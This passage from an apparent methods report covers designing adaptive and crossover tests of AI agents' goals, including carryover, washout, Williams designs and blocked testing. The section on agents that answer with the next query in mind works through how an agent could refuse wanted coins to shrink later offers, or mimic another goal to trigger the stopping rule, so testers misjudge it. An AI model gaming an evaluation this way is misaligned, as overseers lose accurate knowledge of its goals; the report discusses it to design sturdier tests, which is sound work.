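For an agent, interleaving makes each query depend less on the answer just before it, since half the time the previous trial belongs to the other staircase. It also shows whether the result depends on the starting point. It cannot remove carryover that affects both staircases alike. If taking one coin raises the agent's log-odds by 0.8 for the rest of the series, a staircase that starts at 2 steps and another that starts at 20 will both settle around 12, and the tester might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation of that value.

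### Agents that answer with the next query in mind

Cornsweet pointed out that subjects who understand a staircase procedure could manipulate it at will, and inferred that an honest subject's biases could also affect the results, especially if the subject knew the purpose of the study. The paper did not measure this possible effect.

An agent in a maze can have a large incentive to refuse coins it wants, because each refusal shortens the next detour. Suppose an agent values a coin at 10 steps and the first detour is 9 steps. If it takes every coin with a detour under 10 steps, the detour alternates between 9 and 10, and in 40 trials the agent collects 20 coins for a net gain of one step each, or 20 steps in all. If it refuses the first eight coins, the detour shrinks to one step. It can then alternate between taking a coin at one step and refusing one at two, which gives it 16 coins for a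 net gain of nine steps each, or 144 in all. The staircase then hovers between one and two steps, and the tester concludes that the agent places little value on coins.

Interleaving does not protect against this strategy. Cornsweet's argument covers a subject who ignores the stimulus, but this agent looks at each detour and refuses the long ones, so it can drive both staircases down together. The stopping rule is also easy to exploit, because an end-seeker could pass for a coin-seeker by going to the coin in just three consecutive runs, which ends the test.

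Resets weaken the incentive to refuse coins, because a clone that refuses gains nothing if a different clone receives the better offer. They don't remove it in every case, because an agent that learned in training to invest in later rounds, like some of Krueger and colleagues' learners, might refuse coins even in a single trial. An agent that cares about the test's verdict has a motive to influence it even with resets. Fixing the queries beforehand removes the incentive to improve later offers, as do the blocked designs in the next section, but both require more trials.

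### Systems that nobody can reset

When a system can't be reset, the experimenter has to work with carryover. Glynn, Johari and Rasouli (2020), in *Adaptive Experimental Design with Temporal Interference*, start with the example of a ride-hailing company comparing two ways of matching drivers to passengers. The company can't run both at once, so it alternates between them. Each method then starts with the drivers wherever the other method left them, which biases a simple comparison of averages. Glynn and colleagues call this carryover through the environment "temporal interference".

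Their solution makes carryover part of the model. The system is always in one of a finite number of known states, and each method moves it between states with its own fixed but unknown probabilities. The experimenter estimates where each method leads from each state and what reward it earns there, then uses these estimates, rather than the average over each method's intervals, to calculate the average reward the method would reach if it ran alone indefinitely. This estimate converges on the true value as the data grow, even though the methods keep interfering with each other.

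Choosing the method adaptively also makes the experiment more efficient, because the experimenter can use carryover from one method to reach states where they need data on the other. In one example, 100 states form a ring, one method moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and only state 1 gives a reward. Running one method alone for 400 steps visits state 1 only four times. An experimenter who uses each method to undo the other's last move returns to state 1 every second step, and gets 100 observations of each method's reward from the same 400 steps.

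Glynn and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, OnlineETI. At each step it estimates how often to use each method in the current state, and follows that plan apart from a small, shrinking share of random choices. They prove that, in the limit of a long experiment, its final estimate has the lowest variance attainable within a broad class of designs. They leave short experiments to future work, and the paper reports no experiment on a real system.

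The copying agent would fit this framework, since the only state it carries is the direction of its last run. The theory, like the method of Rivest and Schapire, requires a system that can return to every state, which rules out a language model in one long conversation. The approach suits agents with a small memory that the tester can read, and physical environments, such as a robot's workspace, that a few observable facts describe well enough.

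### Adaptive tests of AI agents

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of adaptive testing for language models, reviews methods that update an estimate of a model's ability after each answer and then pick the most informative next question, as well as methods that decide when to stop. The drawbacks it lists include that models are harder to compare because they follow different paths through the test, and that the chosen questions may no longer represent the whole benchmark. If each question is asked in a fresh conversation, carryover cannot enter through the context, and the remaining distortions are of the kind that Nie and colleagues describe.

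Tests of behaviour are more exposed to carryover. The auditor in Anthropic's Petri chooses each message based on the target's replies, usually within one conversation, so an early reply affects both the target's context and what the auditor does next. This is often deliberate, since some behaviour appears only after several turns, but a tester cannot treat the turns of one audit as independent trials.

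The measurements of carryover in language models come from tests whose order was fixed beforehand. Temkit and Armstrong prepared the earlier answers, and even when Temkit's models judged items in sequence, the models' answers did not affect which item came next. The error rates for stopping rules and the shifts in staircases were calculated for invented agents. No published study appears to have measured how carryover changes the conclusion of an adaptive test of an agent's goal.

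In such a study, the experimenter could give a language-model agent a known goal in its instructions, run the stopping rule many times with a full reset before every trial and many times without one, and count the wrong verdicts. If carryover were as strong as in the copying example, about 90 tests of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1.5% and 11.9%. At four or five trials per test, that is only about 800 trials.

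## Crossover designs from medicine and psychology, applied to models

Doctors can't return a patient to a saved state between treatments, so medical statisticians have spent decades studying how to measure the effects of two treatments in one person without the first distorting the results of the second. In a crossover design, each subject receives several treatments in a planned order. The simplest version randomly assigns half the subjects to receive treatment A and then B, and the other half to receive B and then A. Psychologists call this a counterbalanced within-subject design.

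### The algebra of two treatments

Kabaila and Giri (2008), in *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, use a model that Grizzle proposed in 1965. A response is the sum of an overall average μ, the subject's own level, a period effect π, a treatment effect τ and chance error. In the second period it also includes a carryover effect λ from the first treatment. Averaged over many subjects, the responses are:

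| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | μ + π₁ + τA | μ + π₂ + τB + λA |
| B then A | μ + π₁ + τB | μ + π₂ + τA + λB |

Subtracting each subject's second response from the first removes μ and the subject's own level. The average differences are

- A then B: (π₁ − π₂) + (τA − τB) − λA
- B then A: (π₁ − π₂) − (τA − τB) − λB

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes the period effects and counts the treatment difference twice. Halving the result gives the usual crossover estimate:

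estimate = (τA − τB) − (λA − λB)/2

Equal carryover from the two treatments cancels, however large it is. If it is unequal, half the difference stays in the estimate.

Suppose a tester compares two wordings of an instruction, giving one group of agents A then B and the other B then A. The tester estimates the effect by averaging the difference between A and B across the two groups. In a first trial, agents take a coin 70% of the time under A and 50% under B, and a period effect adds 5 points to every second trial. If each wording also adds 8 points to the trial after it, the estimate is 20 points, which is correct. If A adds 12 points and B adds nothing, the group that starts with A takes the coin in 70% and then 67% of trials, and the other group in 50% and then 75%. The estimate is then (3 + 25)/2 = 14 points.

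In medicine, one treatment can carry over more than another. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of an active drug and a placebo. The placebo has no effect to carry over, but a patient who takes it second may still be feeling the drug, which would make the placebo seem to work. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, note that researchers usually can't verify in advance that carryover is equal, and they advise against using these designs to estimate an average treatment effect unless practical constraints require it.

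### The two-stage test and its failure

A researcher who suspects unequal carryover can ignore the second period. The first-period responses alone give an unbiased estimate of τA − τB, but a less precise one, because the comparison is between different people. Grizzle proposed using a test to choose between this estimate and the crossover estimate. The sum of each subject's two responses contains the same period and treatment effects in both groups, so the group averages of these sums differ only by λA − λB. The researcher tests whether this difference is zero. If the test finds no significant difference, the researcher uses the crossover estimate, and otherwise only the first period.

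This two-stage procedure became standard. Hills and Armitage endorsed it in 1979, and the drug company that the statistician Stephen Senn joined in 1987 had a program that ran it automatically. Because the sums still contain each subject's own level, the carryover test has low power, so researchers usually set its significance threshold at 10% instead of 5%.

In 1989, the statistician Peter Freeman examined the whole procedure in *The performance of the two-stage analysis of two-treatment, two-period cross-over trials*. He found that it declares a treatment difference too often even when there is no carryover, and far too often when there is. Larger samples make this worse, because smaller amounts of carryover are then enough to cause the problem. He concluded that the procedure was too misleading to be of practical use.

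The fault arises when, by chance, more people who score high whatever they take end up in the group that starts with A. Their sums are high, which looks like carryover, and their first responses are also high, which looks like a benefit of A. Researchers who follow the carryover test therefore tend to switch to the first-period comparison in the trials where it is misleading. The crossover estimate would have avoided this problem because it compares each person with themselves.

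Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, compared three analyses on 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment difference and no carryover. At the 5% level, about 50 trials should give a false positive. The crossover test gave 50 and the first-period test 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period test was also significant.

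The formulas from Kabaila and Giri give similar results. The correlation between the carryover test and the first-period test is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between a subject's two responses. For Senn's ρ of 0.7, this is 0.92, the same as in the simulation. When the carryover test is run at the 10% level, the procedure's actual error rate ranges from about 7% when ρ is 0 to 9.5% when ρ is close to 1. These rates assume no carryover, which is the best case for the procedure.

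Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, complains of still meeting the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* followed it, using only first-period data for an arithmetic test that showed significant carryover and the standard analysis for tests that showed none. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 36 trials and found no evidence that any had controlled for carryover. Four had relied on a carryover test that was not significant.

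### The carryover gap

Crossovers have recently become more popular in political science, where surveys ask people the same question under two conditions. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, re-examined the statistics for this setting. They call the difference in average carryover between the two orders, δ = λB − λA, the carryover gap. The usual estimate is the treatment effect plus δ/2, which is the earlier formula with the sign written the other way. Even if treatment and carryover effects differ from person to person, the estimate is unbiased as long as the average carryover is equal in both orders.

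Liu and Zhang tried the carryover test on a survey experiment in which 453 respondents rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. They found no significant difference in carryover between the two question orders. They then created a difference by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had rated "welfare" first. The test still did not detect it, although a difference of that size shifts the estimated effect of −0.28 points by 0.10. With 80% power, the test in this experiment could detect a carryover difference of 0.34 points, while the first answers alone could detect a treatment effect of 0.20. A study large enough for a reliable carryover test is therefore usually large enough to estimate the treatment effect from first answers alone, without a crossover.

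Liu and Zhang also calculated how often the two-stage procedure's 95% confidence interval contains the true effect. For this experiment, it does so 92.4% of the time with no gap, but only 43.3% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points. Always using the crossover estimate doesn't solve the problem either, because if there is a gap, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Their alternative is to report how large the gap would have to be to change the conclusion. If *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, the result stops being significant when the gap reaches

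2 × (1 − 1.96/|*t*|)

times the estimate, in the same direction. In the example with two wordings, suppose the 14-point estimate has a standard error of 3 points. Then *t* is about 4.7, and the gap would have to be about 16 points, with B carrying over more than A. A tester can then argue about whether 16 points is plausible, which is more useful than knowing that a weak test found nothing.

In the eight papers where Liu and Zhang could make the comparison, the gap averaged 0.35 times the estimate. Overturning the result would have taken a gap of 1.17 times the estimate on average. In five of the eight, the gap made the effect look smaller than it was. The review supports the direction of published survey results better than their size, and it includes only results that were originally significant.

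Testers shouldn't use the 0.35 for language models, because a single note greatly changed what some agents did in Liang and colleagues' experiments. If only one of two conditions leads an agent to write such a note, the resulting difference between them could be several times larger than the effect the tester wants to measure.

### Washout and burn-in

The main defence against carryover in medicine is a washout, a gap between treatments in which the first one wears off. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn calls an adequate washout the only defence. Senn's other review, *The AB/BA crossover*, concludes that any rational analysis of such a trial depends on assumptions about carryover. Those assumptions have to come from knowledge of the treatment, since the trial's own data are a poor guide. For example, a drug with a half-life of six hours falls to about 3% of its starting level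 in 30 hours, so a doctor can choose a washout before seeing any results. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, which covers experiments that repeat treatments in a single person, also advises designing trials to avoid carryover where possible, because that is simpler than modelling it.

Unlike a drug, which the body gradually clears, an earlier trial that is still in a language model's conversation stays there word for word, however much time passes. A tester could put neutral tasks between trials, but these add text that may have its own effects, as the general-knowledge questions did for one model in Temkit's control experiment. The tasks work as a true washout only if they push the earlier trial out of the text the model receives, and even then a scaffold may have kept a summary of it.

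Testers can use knowledge of how a model is run to judge the risk of carryover, much as drug researchers use pharmacology. A tester who knows that a scaffold sends only the text of the current conversation, and has checked that it loads no notes, has good reason to expect no carryover through context after a reset. Waiting between trials can still help with effects from the machine, for example by letting a processor cool or a queue of requests clear.

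Some systems never stop running, so researchers cannot insert a gap between conditions. An experiment that alternates between conditions on such a system, like the ride-hailing company's in the previous section, is called a switchback experiment. To reduce carryover, researchers often use burn-in, which means discarding the observations just after each switch. This report earlier used the same term for rebuilding a network's hidden activations. In both cases, the initial period serves only to replace an old state.

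Suppose a tester compares two instructions on a robot that can't be reset, switching between them every hour, and that the old instruction's effect halves every ten minutes after a switch.

| Discarded after each switch | Average carryover in the remaining data, relative to its starting size | Data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 8% | 67% |
| 40 minutes | 3% | 33% |

The tester could keep more data by switching less often, but a slow change in the robot or its surroundings would then be harder to separate from the effect of the instructions.

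Burn-in depends on knowing how long carryover lasts. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, which calls the method an analytic washout, warns that the necessary assumptions can't be tested. They are especially doubtful for a language model in one conversation. If each answer directly affected only the next one, as in the calculation from Simhi and colleagues' refusal data, a 59-point effect would shrink to about 7 points by the fifth turn, and discarding four answers would remove most of it. If an answer shifts the model for the rest of the conversation, as with the 0.8 increase in log-odds in the coin example, no burn-in is long enough.

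### Williams designs

With more than two conditions, a tester can balance not only when each condition appears but also what it follows. A Williams design does both. For four conditions, four sequences are enough:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Clone 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Clone 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Clone 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every condition appears once in each position and immediately follows each other condition exactly once. For example, A follows C in the second row, B in the third and D in the fourth. The first row moves forward through the alphabet by one letter, then two, then three, going back to A after D. Each later row starts one letter further on and makes the same moves, so no ordered pair of neighbours occurs twice.

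With three conditions, any three orders that put each condition once in every position repeat some transitions between conditions and omit others, so the tester needs all six possible orders.

The balance reduces the effect of unequal carryover but doesn't remove it from a simple comparison of averages. Each condition is free of carryover in one row and follows the other three conditions in the remaining rows, but never follows itself. The difference between the averages for A and B is therefore

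(τA − τB) − (λA − λB)/4

The divisor equals the number of conditions. In the example where A adds 12 points to the next trial and B adds nothing, the error would fall from 6 points to 3. A tester can reduce it further by estimating the carryover from each condition and subtracting it, because the design separates a condition's own effect from the carryover of the one before it. This works only if the carryover from A is the same size whatever follows it. Armstrong's results give some reason to doubt that for language models, since the same first answer pushed some second answers toward "Yes" and others toward "No".

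Williams designs also balance only first-order carryover, the effect of the trial immediately before. In the square above, A never comes two places before C. If the effect of a trial lasts for two more trials, each condition must follow every ordered pair of the others equally often. Four conditions have 24 ordered sets of three, and a sequence of four trials contains two of them, so the design needs at least 12 sequences. Twelve are enough if the tester uses the orders that can be made from ABCD with an even number of swaps. Ten conditions need at least 90 sequences. If the whole history matters, as it may for a language model in one conversation, the design is fully balanced only if it includes every possible order, and ten conditions have more than 3.6 million.

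### What clones change

Crossovers became popular because people differ. If a patient's two responses have a correlation of 0.7, a crossover without carryover needs only 30% as many measurements as a trial that gives each patient one treatment. Kabaila and Giri's formula for the ratio is

1 / (1 + σs²/σε²)

where σs² is the variance between subjects and σε² is the variance of chance error within one subject. Clones from the same saved state don't differ from one another, so σs² is zero and the ratio is 1. A crossover with clones costs as many trials as starting a new clone for every query, is no more precise, and adds the risk of carryover.

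Even with people, crossover designs have less of an advantage if researchers have to allow for carryover. Kabaila and Giri constructed a confidence interval that stays valid when there is carryover and is shorter when there is none. They required that it never be much longer than the interval from first-period data alone. Under that limit, testing new subjects with one treatment each gave shorter intervals unless the variance between subjects was more than about 11.6 times the variance within them.

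A crossover is unnecessary even when saved histories vary. If an agent's choices depend on its notes, the tester can start two clones from each saved history, give condition A to one and condition B to the other, and compare them. This removes the differences between histories, as a crossover removes the differences between patients, and neither clone sees both conditions.

Using a fresh clone for each query takes little time or compute unless the environment is slow to restore or a long saved context must be processed again. Testers therefore need crossovers mainly in three situations. The first is when they can't reset the agent, such as a physical robot or a commercial assistant whose memory the company doesn't let them clear. The second is when serving conditions drift during the test, because the order of trials then needs balancing even if each trial uses a fresh clone. The third is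 when they want to measure carryover itself, for example whether refusing one request makes an agent more likely to refuse the next.

Clones make this last question far easier to answer than it is in medicine. Ho and Min define carryover as the difference between a person's second response and the one they would have given at that time without the first treatment. A human crossover trial can't observe the second quantity, but a tester can observe it in models by starting a fresh clone at the moment when another clone begins its second trial. In the example with two wordings, the fresh clone takes the coin 55% of the time under B, and the clone that has just seen A takes it 67% of the time. The difference of 12 percentage points is λA, because the period effect is in both figures and cancels. A test with about 260 clones of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

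The same approach covers two sequences that an ordinary crossover omits, A followed by A and B followed by B. They show whether repetition affects an agent more than switching between A and B does, which matters because researchers often ask the same question many times when testing an agent's goals.

### Balanced order for calls without memory

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) balanced the order of their trials, although no trial should have been able to affect another. They tested language models that compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. They call a preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark.

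The main study used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. For each item, a judge compared an answer with an exact copy of itself and with a worse answer, under both neutral and strict instructions. Each judge made 612 calls. The calls were stateless, so nothing carried over from earlier ones, and the temperature was 0. The researchers still divided the calls into 12 time blocks, separated the copy trials from the matching trials with a worse answer, balanced the order of the instructions and of the two answers, and fixed the whole schedule before the first call.

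They did this because one of their earlier studies used a single deterministic schedule, so drift over time or carryover could have produced some of its results. They argue that comparing conditions requires stable serving and no interference between calls, even when the calls are stateless. They could not rule out effects from cached computations, simultaneous requests or earlier responses. Someone testing a model through a commercial interface can see its name but can't check that its weights stayed the same.

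Suppose a tester runs 600 trials of wording A and then 600 of wording B, and a server update halfway through makes the agent take the coin 5 points more often. The update will look like a 5-point difference between the wordings. If the tester instead runs 12 blocks with 50 trials of each wording, an update between blocks affects both wordings equally, and an update in the middle of a block creates a difference of at most about 0.4 points.

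When Usami and colleagues repeated their earlier study on the same items with a Williams design, all 816 valid verdicts stayed the same. This is good evidence that order didn't matter in their set-up, but theirs was an easy case. The judges ran on the researchers' own machines, and the main study took under five minutes for one judge and just over 14 for the other. A test that runs for days on a company's servers leaves much more time for drift. Agents that take many steps are also far more sensitive to small changes than judges that give one-word verdicts. A balanced schedule needs no extra calls, so testers have little reason to leave it out.

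Balancing trial order spreads the effects of earlier trials evenly but does not remove them, as in Temkit's test with alternating items, so it cannot replace resets.

### Adaptive tests in blocks

A tester can't balance the order of a staircase in advance, but can recover most of the balance by adapting between blocks of queries and not within them:

1. Save the agent's complete state, including its notes and environment.
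2. Use the current odds between the goal hypotheses to choose a block of queries, for example four detours of different lengths around the agent's estimated indifference point.
3. Run every query in the block on new clones of the saved state, in an order that is balanced over time. If resets are too expensive for that, give each clone the whole block in an order from a Williams square.
4. Update the odds only when the block is complete, then choose the next block or stop.
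5. At the end, repeat some queries from the first block on new clones of the same saved state.

Medicine has a precedent for looking at the data only at planned points. *Design considerations in crossover trials with a single interim analysis* (1996) describes how to analyse a crossover trial once before it ends while keeping the overall false positive rate fixed, by dividing that rate between the interim and final analyses. A tester who reports significance tests needs to divide the rate in the same way, but one who multiplies likelihood ratios does not.

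Testing in blocks requires some extra trials. In the CoinRun example, a tester who stops as soon as one direction leads by three needs 4.8 independent runs on average and is wrong 1.5% of the time. If the tester runs blocks of five and checks the lead only after each block, the average rises to 6.8 runs and the error rate falls to 0.8%. Since the clones in a block can run at the same time, the test takes 1.4 rounds on average instead of 4.8.

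Small blocks also keep most of the benefit of adapting when the tester is choosing queries. Suppose an agent's indifference point could be any of 16 detour lengths and the agent never makes a mistake. A tester who chooses each query after seeing the last answer finds the point in four queries. A tester who chooses queries in blocks of three needs six, because each block divides the remaining possibilities by four. A tester who plans every query in advance needs 15.

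With a perfect reset before every trial and a stable server, an ordinary adaptive test has no carryover to avoid, and blocks mainly save time. Blocks matter more when conditions drift. A staircase tests detours far from the indifference point first and closer ones later, so the effect of a change in the server is hard to separate from the effect of a change in the detour. Within a block, every detour runs under the same conditions.

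Blocks also help when resets are incomplete. If each clone answers four queries in a Williams order, a quarter of the trials come first for their clone and are free of carryover, and these first trials are split equally among the detours. The tester can base the verdict on the first trials alone or use them to estimate how much carryover affected the rest. Treating a clone's four answers as independent would bring back the overconfidence that blocks are supposed to prevent.

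An agent also gains less by refusing coins to get shorter detours, because its choices cannot change the other offers in the same block, and new clones receive the next block.

The tester repeats queries at the end to check whether anything changed during the test. This detects only large changes unless the tester runs many of them. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an agent's rate of taking the coin has moved from 50% to 70%, the tester needs about 93 trials at the start and another 93 at the end.

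If the repeated queries in this check give the same results, that doesn't prove that nothing drifted, just as a non-significant carryover test doesn't prove that there was no carryover. The tester should also report how much drift would overturn the conclusion, as Liu and Zhang do. If the results differ, using only the data that seem unaffected repeats the mistake Freeman identified in the two-stage procedure, because the chance variation that triggered the check may also be present in those data.

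When testers of clones detect carryover, they can find the cause, save a new state and run the test again, which was not possible with Grizzle's patients. The random errors in the new trials are independent of those in the old ones. If the two-stage procedure replaced the old first-period data with an entirely new comparison whenever the carryover test was significant, its false-positive rate without carryover would return to 5%. This would not help with carryover that the test had missed, so testers still need a reason to believe that the resets work.
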